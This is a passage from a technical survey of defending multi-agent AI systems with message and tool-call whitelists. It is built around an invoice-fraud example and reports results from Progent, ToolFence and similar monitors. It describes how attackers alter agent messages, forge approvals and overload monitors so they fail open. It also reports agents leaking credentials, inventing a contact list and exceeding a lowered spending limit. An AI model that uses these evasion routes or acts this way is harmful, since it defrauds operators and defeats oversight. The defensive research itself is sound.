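In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) measured the refusal version of the attack without a defence before testing their own. The two papers share a first author, so this is not a fully independent check. With Camel and agents running the small Llama-3.1-8B, success rates were 73.5% to 94.6%. In a complete structure with GPT-4o agents, they were 89.7% on physics questions and 87.6% on mathematics.

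In a group of four Llama agents working on physics questions, attacking one agent produced a refusal 94.6% of the time, attacking two 96.3%, and attacking three 97.2%. Controlling one agent's incoming messages was therefore nearly as effective at causing refusals as controlling three agents' messages.

*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a far lower success rate for a message-hijacking attack modelled on the original. The attack was tested on MMLU questions with eight agents running GPT-4o-mini. Without a defence, it succeeded in 13.99% of cases on average across four structures. The larger group may have made the attack less effective, and the altered messages may have been less persuasive. At its weakest level of persuasion, the original attack had a similar success rate, 13.6%, at causing wrong answers in the complete structure. Any single success rate quoted for this attack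 should probably include the attack's goal and level of persuasion.

### Tests on models from 2026

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) provides the closest evidence on current models. Wang and Mannby tested how models respond to false information from other agents, though they did not intercept messages. The questions were about short fictional stories, so the models could not use background knowledge to answer them.

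When another agent merely asserted a wrong answer, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol never gave up a correct one, and GPT-5.5 did so in 1% of cases. The older GPT-4o-mini gave in 34% of the time, but the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro gave in more often, at 38%.

The strong models did badly when they saw only a report. Wang and Mannby set up a chain in which an attacker misled a worker agent, and the worker then reported its conclusion to an aggregator that never saw the attacker's story. They tested five models as the aggregator, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-sol. The aggregators gave the wrong answer in 94.7% to 98.0% of cases, depending on the model. When the worker was honest, they were never wrong in 780 trials.

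A second experiment used forged records in a store of files. Claude Opus 5 accepted the most elaborate forgery in 1 of 180 cases when it searched the files itself, but accepted the false claim in 75 of 180 when it had to rely on a report from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Explicit instructions to AI readers, by contrast, failed everywhere Wang and Mannby tried them.

The label on a message also affected whether models accepted it. They accepted the same false report 85% of the time when it arrived as a sub-agent's tool result and 46% when it arrived as a message from a peer. An attacker may therefore gain more by altering what a tool or sub-agent returns than by impersonating a peer.

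These results suggest that He and colleagues' attacker, which relies on persuasive instructions, would succeed less often against some of the best current models. Resistance to such instructions would not help much against an attacker who quietly changes a fact in an ordinary report. A designer also can't assume that every recent model resists instructions or tricks. In a different attack, on agents that use the web, *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked the user's credentials in 99% of trials and GPT-5.2 in 96%, compared with 40% for GPT-5.4.

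Access to the original evidence made the largest difference in Wang and Mannby's tests. When they gave the five aggregators the source text along with the misled worker's report, none of them gave a wrong answer in 780 trials, although the workers were wrong as often as before. The payer on invoice 1042 is like an aggregator without the source, because it receives an account number from the planner and has no invoice or supplier record to compare it with.

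## Checking each message against a whitelist

A monitor between the agents could keep a copy of the company's supplier register, which the payer on invoice 1042 lacks, and a record of the messages it has already delivered. With these and a list of rules, a fairly short program can check each message before it arrives, without using a language model.

### One check from start to finish

The monitor handles a message in eight steps:

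1. It captures the message and holds it.
2. It identifies the sender.
3. It looks up whether this sender may write to this receiver.
4. It checks the message's type and fields.
5. It checks the values in those fields.
6. It checks that the message is due now and does not repeat an earlier one.
7. It delivers the message, blocks it or passes it to a person.
8. It logs the message and the decision.

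Steps 2 to 6 can be written as one formula. For a message m from sender s to receiver r, with h as the record of earlier messages:

Deliver(m) = Sender(m, s) ∧ Route(s, r) ∧ Form(m) ∧ Values(m) ∧ Due(m, h) ∧ New(m, h)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so the monitor delivers the message only if all six conditions are true. If it cannot work out whether a condition is true, it treats the condition as false.

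| Condition | True when | Part of the attack it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The message comes from the agent it names | An outsider writes in the planner's name |
| Route | The list lets this sender write to this receiver | A rogue agent writes to an agent it has no business with |
| Form | The type is on the list for this route, and the fields are exactly the listed ones | The attacker adds an instruction or an argument |
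| Values | Every value is on a list, within a range or equal to a trusted record | The attacker changes an account number |
| Due | Earlier messages make this one a valid next step | The attacker forges an approval for an invoice nobody submitted |
| New | The monitor has not delivered this message before | The attacker resends an old, genuine approval |

Each added condition blocks more attacks, but also more honest messages. Suppose each condition wrongly rejects 1% of honest messages, independently of the others. About 94% of honest messages then pass all six (0.99⁶), and a job that needs nine messages in a row avoids a wrongful block only about 58% of the time (0.99⁵⁴). Each condition's error rate therefore has to be far below 1%, which is realistic for comparing account numbers but much less so for anything that involves judgement.

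A monitor has to capture writes to shared files as well as messages, because agents can influence each other through both. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file named after the list, and every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although humans repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

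An agent may also open a channel that the monitor does not cover. Reid and colleagues cite a demonstration by Zenity Labs, a security research group, in which a prompt injection got an OpenClaw agent to add a chat connection and respond to an attacker's bot over Telegram. Network rules can prevent this by making the monitor the only endpoint an agent can reach. Open Security Architecture, a library of security designs, calls for network policies that whitelist only the endpoints an agent needs.

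A message can give a false sender name, so the Sender condition needs proof, such as a digital signature. RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks* lists authentication, authorisation and data integrity as separate principles for communication between agents, and a list of routes provides only authorisation.

A message should fail the form check if it has an extra field or is missing one. When a message passes, the monitor should build a new message from the fields it has checked and deliver that instead of the original, because two programs can read the same malformed message differently. If the account field appears twice, for example, the monitor might check one entry while the payer uses the other.

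Checking values is only as reliable as the record they are checked against. If the reader can edit the supplier register, an attacker who fools the reader can change the register before changing the message. The record also has to be current. Reid and colleagues describe a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend 20,000 dollars, notices during the negotiation that it meant 10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent checks its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A monitor that looked up the limit at every message would have blocked the deal.

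Due and New require the monitor to keep a record of what it has already delivered, and not every product links events this way. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes AGT, a rule-based checker that the company says applies equally to tool calls and to messages between agents. AGT checks each call separately and does not yet link permitted calls that together do something malicious.

### Passing a message to a person, and logging it

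Some failures are worth reviewing, such as a new supplier's first invoice, which fails the Values check. The monitor can hold such a message until someone decides whether to allow it.

Human review works only if few messages need it. Reid and colleagues warn that people who face repeated approval requests start approving them by reflex, and that an overloaded reviewer can let errors through long before anyone notices. They suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer and adding known errors to the queue to see how many the reviewer catches. When the queue exceeds the limit, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. Otherwise an attacker could send a hundred unusual but harmless messages and hide a harmful one among them.

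The log should include delivered and blocked messages, the version of the list in force, and the condition each blocked message failed. Operators can then look for patterns that no single message shows. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* describes how to record the normal rate of messages between agents and raise an alert when the rate changes or an unexpected communication path appears. These alerts come in near real time, but the messages that trigger them may already have arrived.

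### The rules for invoice 1042

The invoice company needs rules for two kinds of message, and its monitor refuses everything else. The company adds a supplier number to the reader's message so the monitor can look up the right account. The 10,000 euro limit in this example is arbitrary.

| | Reader to planner | Planner to payer |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Invoice details | Payment approval |
| Fields | Invoice number, supplier number, amount, account | Invoice number, amount, account |
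| Values | The register has this account for this supplier, and the amount is above 0 and at most 10,000 euros | The amount and account equal those in the invoice details |
| Due | The reader has an invoice waiting | The monitor has delivered the details of this invoice |
| New | No earlier details for this invoice | No earlier approval for this invoice |

If an attacker changes account A to account B in the reader's message, the message fails the Values check because the register has account A. A sentence about the supplier changing banks fails the Form check because there is no field for it. An old approval fails the New check.

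A forged approval is harder to stop. It fails the Due condition if the attacker sends it before the invoice details have arrived. But suppose the details have arrived, and the planner is about to reject the invoice because the goods never came. A forged approval with the right amount and account then passes every condition except Sender, and the monitor will deliver it if the company can't verify who sent it.

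Some changes get through even with perfect identification. If the attacker changes 4,800 euros to 8,400 in the reader's message, the amount is still under the limit and the account is still correct. The planner approves 8,400, and the approval matches the details the monitor recorded. The company could add a rule that compares the amount with the purchase order, but it would then have to maintain another trusted record.

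The rules also block some honest messages. If the supplier really has changed banks, its invoices will be blocked until somebody updates the register. That person should confirm the change by calling a number the company already had, because a fraudster could put their own number on the invoice.

Blocking a message still leaves the invoice unpaid. An attacker who only wants to stop the company's payments can damage every message so that the monitor blocks them all. When an attacker controls a link, the monitor can only turn a wrong payment into a missing one, which usually costs the company less and is much easier to notice.

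### What the company gains by listing routes

A system of n agents has n(n − 1) possible directed routes, because each agent could write to every other. Ten agents have 90 possible routes. If they work in a chain, they need only nine, so a whitelist of those nine excludes the other 81. If each agent also replies to the one before it, the whitelist needs 18. The three-agent invoice company has six possible routes and uses two.

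The whitelist limits what an attacker can do with one compromised agent. In the chain, that agent can write to only one other agent instead of nine, and any message that skips ahead to the last agent fails the Route check. The damage can still spread along the whole chain if each agent passes it to the next over a permitted route.

The route list gives no protection against an attacker who already controls one of the nine listed links. A short list is also a poor reason to choose a chain, because chains were the structure most vulnerable to wrong answers in He and colleagues' tests. A debate among ten agents may need all 90 routes, so the list would block nothing, but the other agents can at least object to a false answer.

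### Where to put the monitor

The monitor can run at the sender, at the receiver, or at a central broker that relays all messages. Its position determines whether it checks a message before or after the attacker changes it.

| Where the message changes | Check at the sender sees | Check at the broker sees | Check at the receiver sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the sending agent's model and its software | Changed message | Changed message | Changed message |
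| Between the sender and the broker | Original | Changed message | Changed message |
| Between the broker and the receiver | Original | Original | Changed message |
| Between the receiver's check and its model | Original | Original | Original |

If a message is checked before the attacker intercepts it, the attacker can change it afterwards, and the approval doesn't cover the version that the receiver gets. The last check therefore has to come after the last place where the message can change. A signature on the approved message can let the receiver rely on an earlier check, provided the receiver verifies the signature and the attacker doesn't have the key.

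The bottom row of the table describes an agent that reaches its model through a malicious router. The planner's software receives the correct invoice details and the receiver's check approves them, but the router changes account A to account B on the way to the planner's model. This happens after all checks on that message, but a check on the planner's next message can detect it, because the approval will name account B while the monitor's record has account A. The payer's next step is a payment, so there the monitor has to check the tool call instead.

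A check at the sender is still useful against an attacker who only reads messages. The attacker can copy confidential data once it is on the link, so blocking the message at the receiver is too late. Reid and colleagues therefore list filters that inspect data before an agent passes it to another organisation.

A broker handles every message, so it is the natural place to keep a record of earlier ones. A check at the payer covers only the approvals the payer receives, so it can't compare an approval with the invoice details unless it gets those details from somewhere else. With a central broker, the company also needs only one copy of the whitelist. The host service in AutoGen's distributed mode is already in this position. But anyone who takes over the broker controls both the messages and the check on them, so a company with a broker should keep at least a small check at the agents that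 can do the most harm.

If all the agents run in one process, the monitor can be a function that the framework calls before it delivers each message. But an agent that can run its own code in that process might be able to alter the monitor, which would violate Anderson's requirement that nobody can tamper with it.

### When the monitor fails

A monitor can crash, fall behind or lose its connection to the supplier register. The operator has to decide in advance whether messages then stop (failing closed) or continue unchecked (failing open).

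If the monitor fails open, an attacker can bypass all six conditions by overloading it and then sending the altered message. If it fails closed, the attacker can halt the work by overloading it. An attacker on the channel gains little from this, because they can usually withhold messages anyway. It matters more if an outsider who can't change messages can flood the monitor with traffic.

For the invoice company, stopping is the better choice. A supplier who gets paid a day late may complain, but the bank may be unable to recover 4,800 euros from account B. Stopping could do more harm where the agents handle an emergency. Reid and colleagues mention a trial by the telecommunications company Telstra in which agents respond to an outage by moving critical network applications to healthy hardware. A monitor that failed closed during the outage might prolong it. An operator can set the rule separately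 for each type of message, so that a status update continues while a payment approval waits.

If the monitor restarts with an empty record, an approval from last month will look new. The monitor needs to store its record where it will survive a crash, or hold all messages until someone restores the record.

Operators should test this before relying on it. Reid and colleagues list a form of testing in which engineers deliberately introduce faults, such as malformed messages and delayed responses, and measure whether the system contains or amplifies them. The invoice company could add a test that switches off the monitor halfway through a batch of payments.

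### Free text

A whitelist can list every acceptable route, message type and field value, but it can't list every acceptable sentence in English. If the company has 200 suppliers, the supplier field has 200 acceptable values. A 20-word note drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 words has 10⁶⁰ possible versions, and although most are nonsense, the acceptable ones are still too many to list. Limiting the note's length doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker needs only five words to write "the supplier has changed banks".

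A field that looks structured can also hold free text. If the supplier's name can be any string of characters, an attacker can put an instruction there, and the planner's model will read it. Requiring a supplier number from a fixed list prevents this.

*From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (Deng, Gui and Zhang, 2026) proposes a partial remedy for messages that need text. It suggests that message formats should make explicit which part is instruction and which is content, and that the protocol or the software coordinating the agents should enforce the separation. Otherwise, according to the paper, a single step between agents can bring hidden instructions back into the chain. In the invoice company, the type "payment approval" would be the instruction and everything else would be content. The label helps the software route the message, but it cannot guarantee that a model will ignore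 an instruction in the content. Some operators use another model to judge the text, but this is no longer a whitelist check.

The more thorough solution is to replace text with fields. Reid and colleagues call such messages structured handoffs and count them among the most effective technical investments for a company that runs its own agents, more for reliability than for security. In their hypothetical example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes on a correct sentence that leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. With a form, those two fields would have been empty, and the booking agent would have asked for the missing details.

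The form limits what the agents can tell each other. If the contractor also has to be home by Thursday evening and the form has no field for it, that information never reaches the booking agent. Whoever designs the form has to foresee every kind of information the agents will need, which is feasible for invoices but much harder for research or open-ended negotiation. Reid and colleagues found the same tradeoff in the tightly limited systems that companies already offer to customers, where constraints make an agent easier to control but less able to solve problems.

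Limiting messages to fixed fields can also remove useful evidence. In Wang and Mannby's experiments, models stopped accepting false reports once they could also read the source text. A planner that receives only four fields cannot detect that the invoice lists a different account. The company could let the planner fetch the original invoice by its number from a protected archive, so that the attacker on the link cannot change it. But the planner would then read free text again, including any instruction a dishonest supplier had written into the invoice.

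In the customer-service systems that Reid and colleagues examined, a router agent typically passes the customer's full request to a specialist agent, sometimes with a set of structured fields. A whitelist could check the fields and the route, but the customer's words would pass through unchecked.

### The Australian report and its source

A report by Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, is a prominent reference for this defence. They wrote it for the Australian government's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which published it in August 2026. They suggest restricting agents to monitored channels, for example with "whitelists for agent traffic".

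The suggestion is weaker than a government recommendation. Reid and colleagues state that they do not prescribe specific controls and leave the choice to each organisation. They offer the whitelist as a defence against cascading infection, in which a malicious instruction spreads from agent to agent, and do not propose it specifically against interception. A compromised agent may reword the instruction when passing it on, so a list of forbidden phrases would probably miss it. A list of permitted routes would still limit which agents the compromised agent could reach directly.

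For the whitelist, Reid and colleagues cite a web page called "Framework comparisons" from AIUC-1, a standard for companies that deploy AI agents. arc42's *AIUC-1* describes the standard as a commercial initiative driven by a single small company. The January 2026 version has 49 requirements, which LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* summarises in a sentence or so each. None of the summaries mentions a whitelist for traffic between agents. The closest requirements are to restrict an agent's actions to its declared objectives and to prevent unauthorised tool calls. Reid and colleagues also cite the page for logging, and one of the 49 requirements is to log model activity.

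The detailed text of the standard may cover more than the summaries do. But *AIUC-1* (2026), a comparison released in May 2026 by the software security foundation OWASP, identifies eight areas where the standard may need new or expanded requirements. These include agent identity, architectural monitoring and schema controls, all of which a message whitelist needs. The citation therefore supports the general idea of restricting what agents can do, but it does not measure how well a whitelist stops an attack.

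### Who can write and enforce the list

Reid and colleagues more usefully divide deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share.

In the simplest tier, one organisation runs every agent. It can write the whitelist, force all traffic through a monitor and change the rules whenever it likes. The invoice company appears to belong here, but Reid and colleagues warn that companies can wrongly assume they are in this tier when they deal with customers or suppliers, who may be using their own agents. If a supplier's agent writes to the company's reader agent, the company controls only one end of that link.

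In the next tier, several organisations run agents under agreed rules, as in an online marketplace or a standing contract between a buyer and a supplier. Reid and colleagues place the traffic whitelist here, in the participants' shared infrastructure. The participants can write the rules together, or a platform can set them as a condition of entry. The participants also need to agree on what the fields mean. Two companies may both accept a field called "authorised", while one takes it to mean that a manager has approved the payment and the other that the budget exists. A message with this field passes the Form check on both sides and can still cause a wrong payment.

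Each company sees only its own part of the system, so a dispute over a blocked or altered message may be hard to settle. Reid and colleagues suggest that every participant sign the records of its own agents' actions. The signature commits the participant to the record, though it doesn't prove that the action happened. The operator of the shared platform is well placed to alter messages itself, so each company also has reason to run its own check at the receiver.

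The last tier is the open internet, where agents deal with unknown agents and no authority can impose a common list. Reid and colleagues point out that no platform sits between the participants, so by default there is no central point for monitoring all the traffic and nobody to do it. A company can still enforce a list at its own boundary. If it admits only known senders, it gives up the main reason for operating in the open. It can instead admit anyone but restrict what strangers may ask for. For example, a shop might accept product questions from any agent but refuse a request to send a refund to a new account.

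## Checking each tool call against a whitelist

An altered message usually causes harm through a later tool call. If an attacker changes account A to account B and every message check misses it, the company loses no money until the payer calls the payment tool. A monitor in front of that tool can refuse the payment, wherever the change happened. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts its monitor at this point because an agent affects the outside world only through tool calls.

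Some attacks succeed without a forbidden tool call. In the agent-in-the-middle attacks tested by He et al., the attacker caused refusals, produced wrong answers and planted code. A whitelist of tool calls would not stop the refusals or wrong answers, because they are only text. It would probably also let the planted code through, because an agent can write that code to a file with a permitted call.

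### Closing the other routes to a tool

The monitor works only if every call goes through it. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, tested a separate gateway with two agent programs that still had built-in tools for files, web pages and shell commands. The model carried out the sensitive action with the built-in tools and never contacted the gateway. One remedy is to keep passwords and keys away from the agents. Kodathala's gateway releases a credential only after it has approved the call. The invoice company could do this with its bank login, so that the payer cannot pay anyone without the monitor's approval.

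Progent can run as a proxy outside the agent, where it doesn't check calls to built-in tools, or as a library inside the agent's program, where it does. But Kodathala argues that an attacker who compromises the program also compromises any permission system inside it. Anderson wanted a monitor that nobody could bypass or tamper with, and the proxy is weak on the first requirement and the library on the second.

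A monitor at the tool also catches changes made by a malicious model router, because the router alters the call before the agent's software receives it.

### Tool names

The simplest whitelist specifies which tools each agent may call. In the invoice company, only the payer may call the payment tool, so a payment call from a compromised reader fails.

Developers often put a whitelist in the model's instructions and rely on the model to obey it. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compares this with a proxy that enforces the list outside the model. Uppala built a registry of 507 MCP tools and wrote 200 tasks that tempt an agent to use a tool outside its role. Some tasks asked for the forbidden operation directly or implied it. Others used a senior manager's authority to justify the request, or began with a harmless request. Each model was given 71 to 182 tools at once. The table shows how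 often it chose a forbidden one.

| Model | No whitelist | Whitelist in the prompt | Whitelist enforced by the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The proxy removes forbidden tools from the list before sending it to the model. It checks again when the model makes a call, in case the call is for a tool that wasn't on that list. The median delay was about 1.5 milliseconds on a single test machine. Listing 500 tools in the prompt would use about 25,000 tokens (word fragments) in every request.

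As Uppala states, the 0% follows from the proxy's design. The models could not choose tools that the proxy had removed, so the result would be the same for any model, even one that is easily manipulated. The figure does not measure how often an attacker could bypass the proxy, and it excludes harmful calls to permitted tools. Uppala also assumes that nobody has stolen the key that signs the agents' identity tokens or planted a malicious tool in the registry.

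The proxy also does not stop an agent from passing work to a second agent with broader permissions, and this exclusion matters more for multi-agent systems. For example, the reader in the invoice company can't call the payment tool, but if it sends the planner false details, the payer will make the call for it.

The figures for models with the whitelist only in their prompt probably overstate the problem for stronger models, because Uppala forced the models to call a tool every time, so they could not refuse. A follow-up test let them choose not to call one. Given 100 requests that the permitted tools could not fulfil, and with the whitelist only in the prompt, Haiku made no call 99% of the time, Qwen 35% and Llama 13%.

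The follow-up also included 140 harmless requests. When the proxy replaced the prompt, Llama's success rate on these rose from 77.9% to 82.1%, while Qwen's fell from 60.7% to 48.6% and Haiku's from 19.3% to 18.6%. The proxy did not refuse any permitted call, and Uppala attributes the differences to the change in the tools shown to the models.

### Conditions on arguments

A whitelist of tool names lets the payer call the payment tool with any account number. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, give the example of send_money, which the model can call with any recipient once the list permits the tool. They tested the problem on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data that tools return. A filter that selected tools by name stopped many attacks that needed a different tool, but it did noticeably worse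 when the attacker kept the expected tool and changed an argument.

The invoice company therefore needs a rule about the arguments. The account must be in the supplier register, and the amount must be at most 10,000 euros. In Progent's policy language, it would look roughly like this:

allow pay when { account in [accounts in the register] and 0 < amount and amount ≤ 10,000 }

A Progent policy is a list of such rules. Each rule either allows or forbids calls to one tool under certain conditions. The conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list, test text against a pattern, or combine other conditions with "and", "or" and "not". When an agent makes a call, Progent works through the policy as follows:

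1. It selects the rules for that tool.
2. It tests the forbid rules first and blocks the call if one matches.
3. It then tests the allow rules and runs the call unchanged if one matches.
4. If no rule matches, it blocks the call.

The policy also specifies what happens when a call is blocked. Progent can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message with the reason for the refusal and an instruction to continue the original task. Shi and colleagues use the error message by default. For payments, asking a person seems safer, because an agent that receives an error may retry with different arguments until a call is allowed.

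This rule stops the payment to account B if B is not in the register. Someone has to update the list of accounts whenever the company adds a supplier. The rule would still allow a payment to the wrong registered supplier, or a second payment of the same invoice, because it checks each call separately.

### Conditions that depend on the task or on earlier calls

An agent needs a payment tool to pay a bill, but not to summarise emails. If one policy allowed both tasks, an attacker could use the payment tool while the agent was summarising emails. Progent therefore has a language model write a policy for each task. The model receives only the user's request and the available tools.

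The agent may learn during the task that it needs another tool, so Progent lets a model propose changes to the policy. This model has to read tool results, which may contain an attacker's text. Progent limits the danger by comparing the old and new policies with ordinary software. If A(P) is the set of all calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and an expansion otherwise. Progent checks this with an SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one blocks. If the payment limit falls from 10,000 to 5,000 euros, no such call exists, and Progent applies the change automatically. If the limit rises to 20,000, a payment of 15,000 is such a call, so the change needs approval. An attacker who fools the model still can't widen the policy without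 that approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with agents running GPT-4o. On AgentDojo, attackers succeeded in 39.9% of cases without Progent and in 1.0% with it. On ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, Progent cut the attackers' success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, the researchers approved every expansion of the policy automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few to read. *Bounded Agents* (2026) compares Progent with another monitor, using hand-written policies, and also records no successful attacks against either.

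Shi and colleagues also tested a multi-agent system built with AutoGen, in which a coordinator directed six specialist agents. They placed one monitor around the whole system, and it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. The attackers planted instructions in tool results, though, and did not intercept messages between the agents.

There is little evidence on how well Progent resists attackers who adapt to it. Shi and colleagues tried three such attacks, including one with instructions to the policy model to allow more tools, and the attack success rate rose only slightly. *guardscope* (2026), which examines what runtime monitors check, counts one published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor. That test was also of Progent, which withstood the attack, but it used only one attack template.

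Checking tool calls against a whitelist can also reduce how many harmless tasks an agent completes, by an amount that depends on the setup. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, cite Progent's own AgentDojo figures, where success on harmless tasks fell from 79.4% to 76.3%. They then reran Progent on the banking tasks, using a much smaller model as both the agent and the policy writer. Attack success fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 79.2% to 62.5%. The size of that second drop is uncertain because there were only 16 tasks.

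The attacks that still succeeded in this rerun resemble the invoice 1042 case. Twelve of the 16 came from two requests to pay a bill, neither of which gave the recipient's account. A policy based on such a request can't specify the recipient, so the attacker's account passed. Yu and colleagues' own monitor stopped these attacks with a standing rule that the agent may pay only recipients whom the user has named or already paid. In one of the two tasks, the genuine recipient was also new, so the rule blocked the legitimate payment.

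### Compiling a policy before the agent reads anything

Like Progent, ToolFence uses a model to turn the user's request into a policy before the agent reads any untrusted text. The model receives only the request and operator-reviewed tool definitions, so a tool description that changes after approval can't widen the policy, though it can still mislead the agent.

The policy consists of capabilities. A capability permits one tool, usually for a fixed number of uses, and sets a condition for each argument:

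- The value must match one in the user's request or in a trusted record.
- The value must come from a named field in the output of a named tool.
- The agent may choose the value, if the argument has no bearing on security.

For example, a capability might allow one payment of 100 dollars to BillPay. Ordinary code checks every call against it. A payment to another recipient fails, and so does a second payment to BillPay, because the first payment used up the capability. If the agent needs to make a call that the policy doesn't cover, a separate model reviews the exact call and can add a capability for it.

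Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four benchmarks. These are the results with agents running Qwen3-max:

| Benchmark | Where the attack comes from | Attack success without → with ToolFence | Harmless tasks completed without → with ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Tool results | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| ASB | Tool results and stored memory | 40.2% → 4.2% | 71.5% → 67.2% |
| MCPTox | Tool descriptions | 38.1% → 6.1% | 67.2% → 65.4% |
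| AgentLAB | Records spread over a long task | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% |

In a sample of 200 AgentDojo runs, ToolFence increased the average run time from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds. The weak result on AgentLAB comes partly from the reviewing model. An attacker can spread instructions over several records to make a malicious step look like a necessary part of the job, and the reviewing model then grants too broad a permission.

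Li and colleagues also removed parts of ToolFence one at a time, testing on ASB with agents running Llama 3.3 70B. Without the conditions on arguments, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. Without the reviewing model, it stayed about the same, at 4.8%, but the agents completed only 35.8% of their tasks under attack, down from 44.3%. That was fewer than with no defence (40.1%).

In another test, ToolFence received 285 unauthorised calls. Checking only tool names rejected 31 of them, while checking the full set of conditions rejected 280 and refused none of the 227 legitimate calls. The researchers had added many repeated and out-of-order calls to the test, so the proportions do not reflect a typical attack.

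The five calls that got through all came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. This weakness is more serious between agents, because the payer's "request" is a message from the planner. If the attacker changes the account in that message to B and the monitor compiles its policy from the altered message, it will authorise a payment to B. The policy therefore has to come from the person who started the job or from fixed company rules.

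### The payment rule for invoice 1042

The invoice company makes the same kind of payment every time, so it can write its policy by hand. It adds the invoice number to the payment call, so the monitor can compare the call with earlier messages. For invoice i, account a and amount x, the full rule is:

Pay(i, a, x) = (a ∈ Register) ∧ (0 < x ≤ 10,000) ∧ ((i, a, x) ∈ Approved) ∧ (i ∉ Paid)

Approved contains the approvals the monitor has delivered from the planner to the payer. Paid contains the invoices for which the monitor has already allowed a payment. The monitor has to add the invoice to Paid before the tool runs, or two simultaneous calls could both pass. ToolFence handles its usage limits this way. If the tool confirms that the call did not run, ToolFence allows another attempt. If the outcome is unknown, it keeps the use reserved until someone has checked.

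The table shows what each level of checking would do in five situations.

| What happens | Tool names only | Names and arguments | Full payment rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader calls the payment tool | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| A router changes the account in the payer's call to B, which is not in the register | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| A router changes the account to that of another registered supplier | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
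| The payer pays invoice 1042 a second time | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| The planner approves 8,400 euros because an attacker changed the amount in the reader's message | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

In the last row, the harmful call satisfies every condition, because the attacker changed the amount before the planner approved it.

### Who writes the policy, and what happens when it is wrong

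A handwritten policy reflects what its author foresaw. Kodathala ran the AgentDojo banking tasks with a strict list of payees. The gateway blocked all seven calls that would have sent money to the attacker, but also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient.

Many organisations already have written rules that a model could translate. Yu and colleagues had a model extract rules from customer-service policies for an airline and a shop, and found structural faults in 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the shop rules. One rule blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the two tools that handled the login, so no conversation could proceed. Another required the customer's confirmation just to look up a flight's status. Their software finds such faults by comparing each rule with the definitions of the tools.

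A rule can be valid and still block legitimate work. In a trial on a separate set of tasks, one of Yu and colleagues' rules blocked 95.9% of the calls to one tool in runs where the agent had done its job correctly. They found the fault by replaying old transcripts against the new rules. The invoice company could do the same with last year's payments before turning on its monitor.

When a model writes a new policy for every task, nobody has time to test each one this way. *Sapien* (2026) describes a system that generates the policy once, before the agent starts, and returns refusals to the agent so that it can correct itself. This saves the user from constant approval requests, but it does not help if the policy omits the correct action.

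The whitelist may also lack information that the user provided. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports 22 test runs with false alarms. In 15 of them, the user had named the recipient only in ordinary text, which the whitelist did not use.

To enforce a broad rule such as "never send money", someone or something must decide which tools send money. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tests a model that classifies tools by the actions they can take. Its labels matched those of human reviewers 90.0% of the time for a tool's main action, but only 72.5% of the time for the complete set of actions. When the model classified ten difficult tools ten times each, the action labels for five of them varied between runs. A user's rule could therefore cover a tool in one run and miss it in another.

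### False blocks add up

Even a small error rate matters when an agent makes many calls. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) reports a small error rate for the monitor Aegis, which extracts the text from a call's arguments, scans it for 22 patterns of known attacks, and then applies the operator's policies. Aegis can allow the call, block it or hold it for a person to review.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set that its developers assembled from known techniques. Its scan for attack patterns is a blocklist, so the result is weak evidence for whitelists. Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge that Aegis may miss new kinds of attack. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds per call, which would add less than half a second to a task with 50 calls.

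Aegis also blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in a 50-call task is

1 − (1 − 0.012)⁵⁰ ≈ 45%.

Six errors are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.6%, which puts the chance between 20% and 73%. Keeping that chance below 5% would require an error rate of about 0.1% per call.

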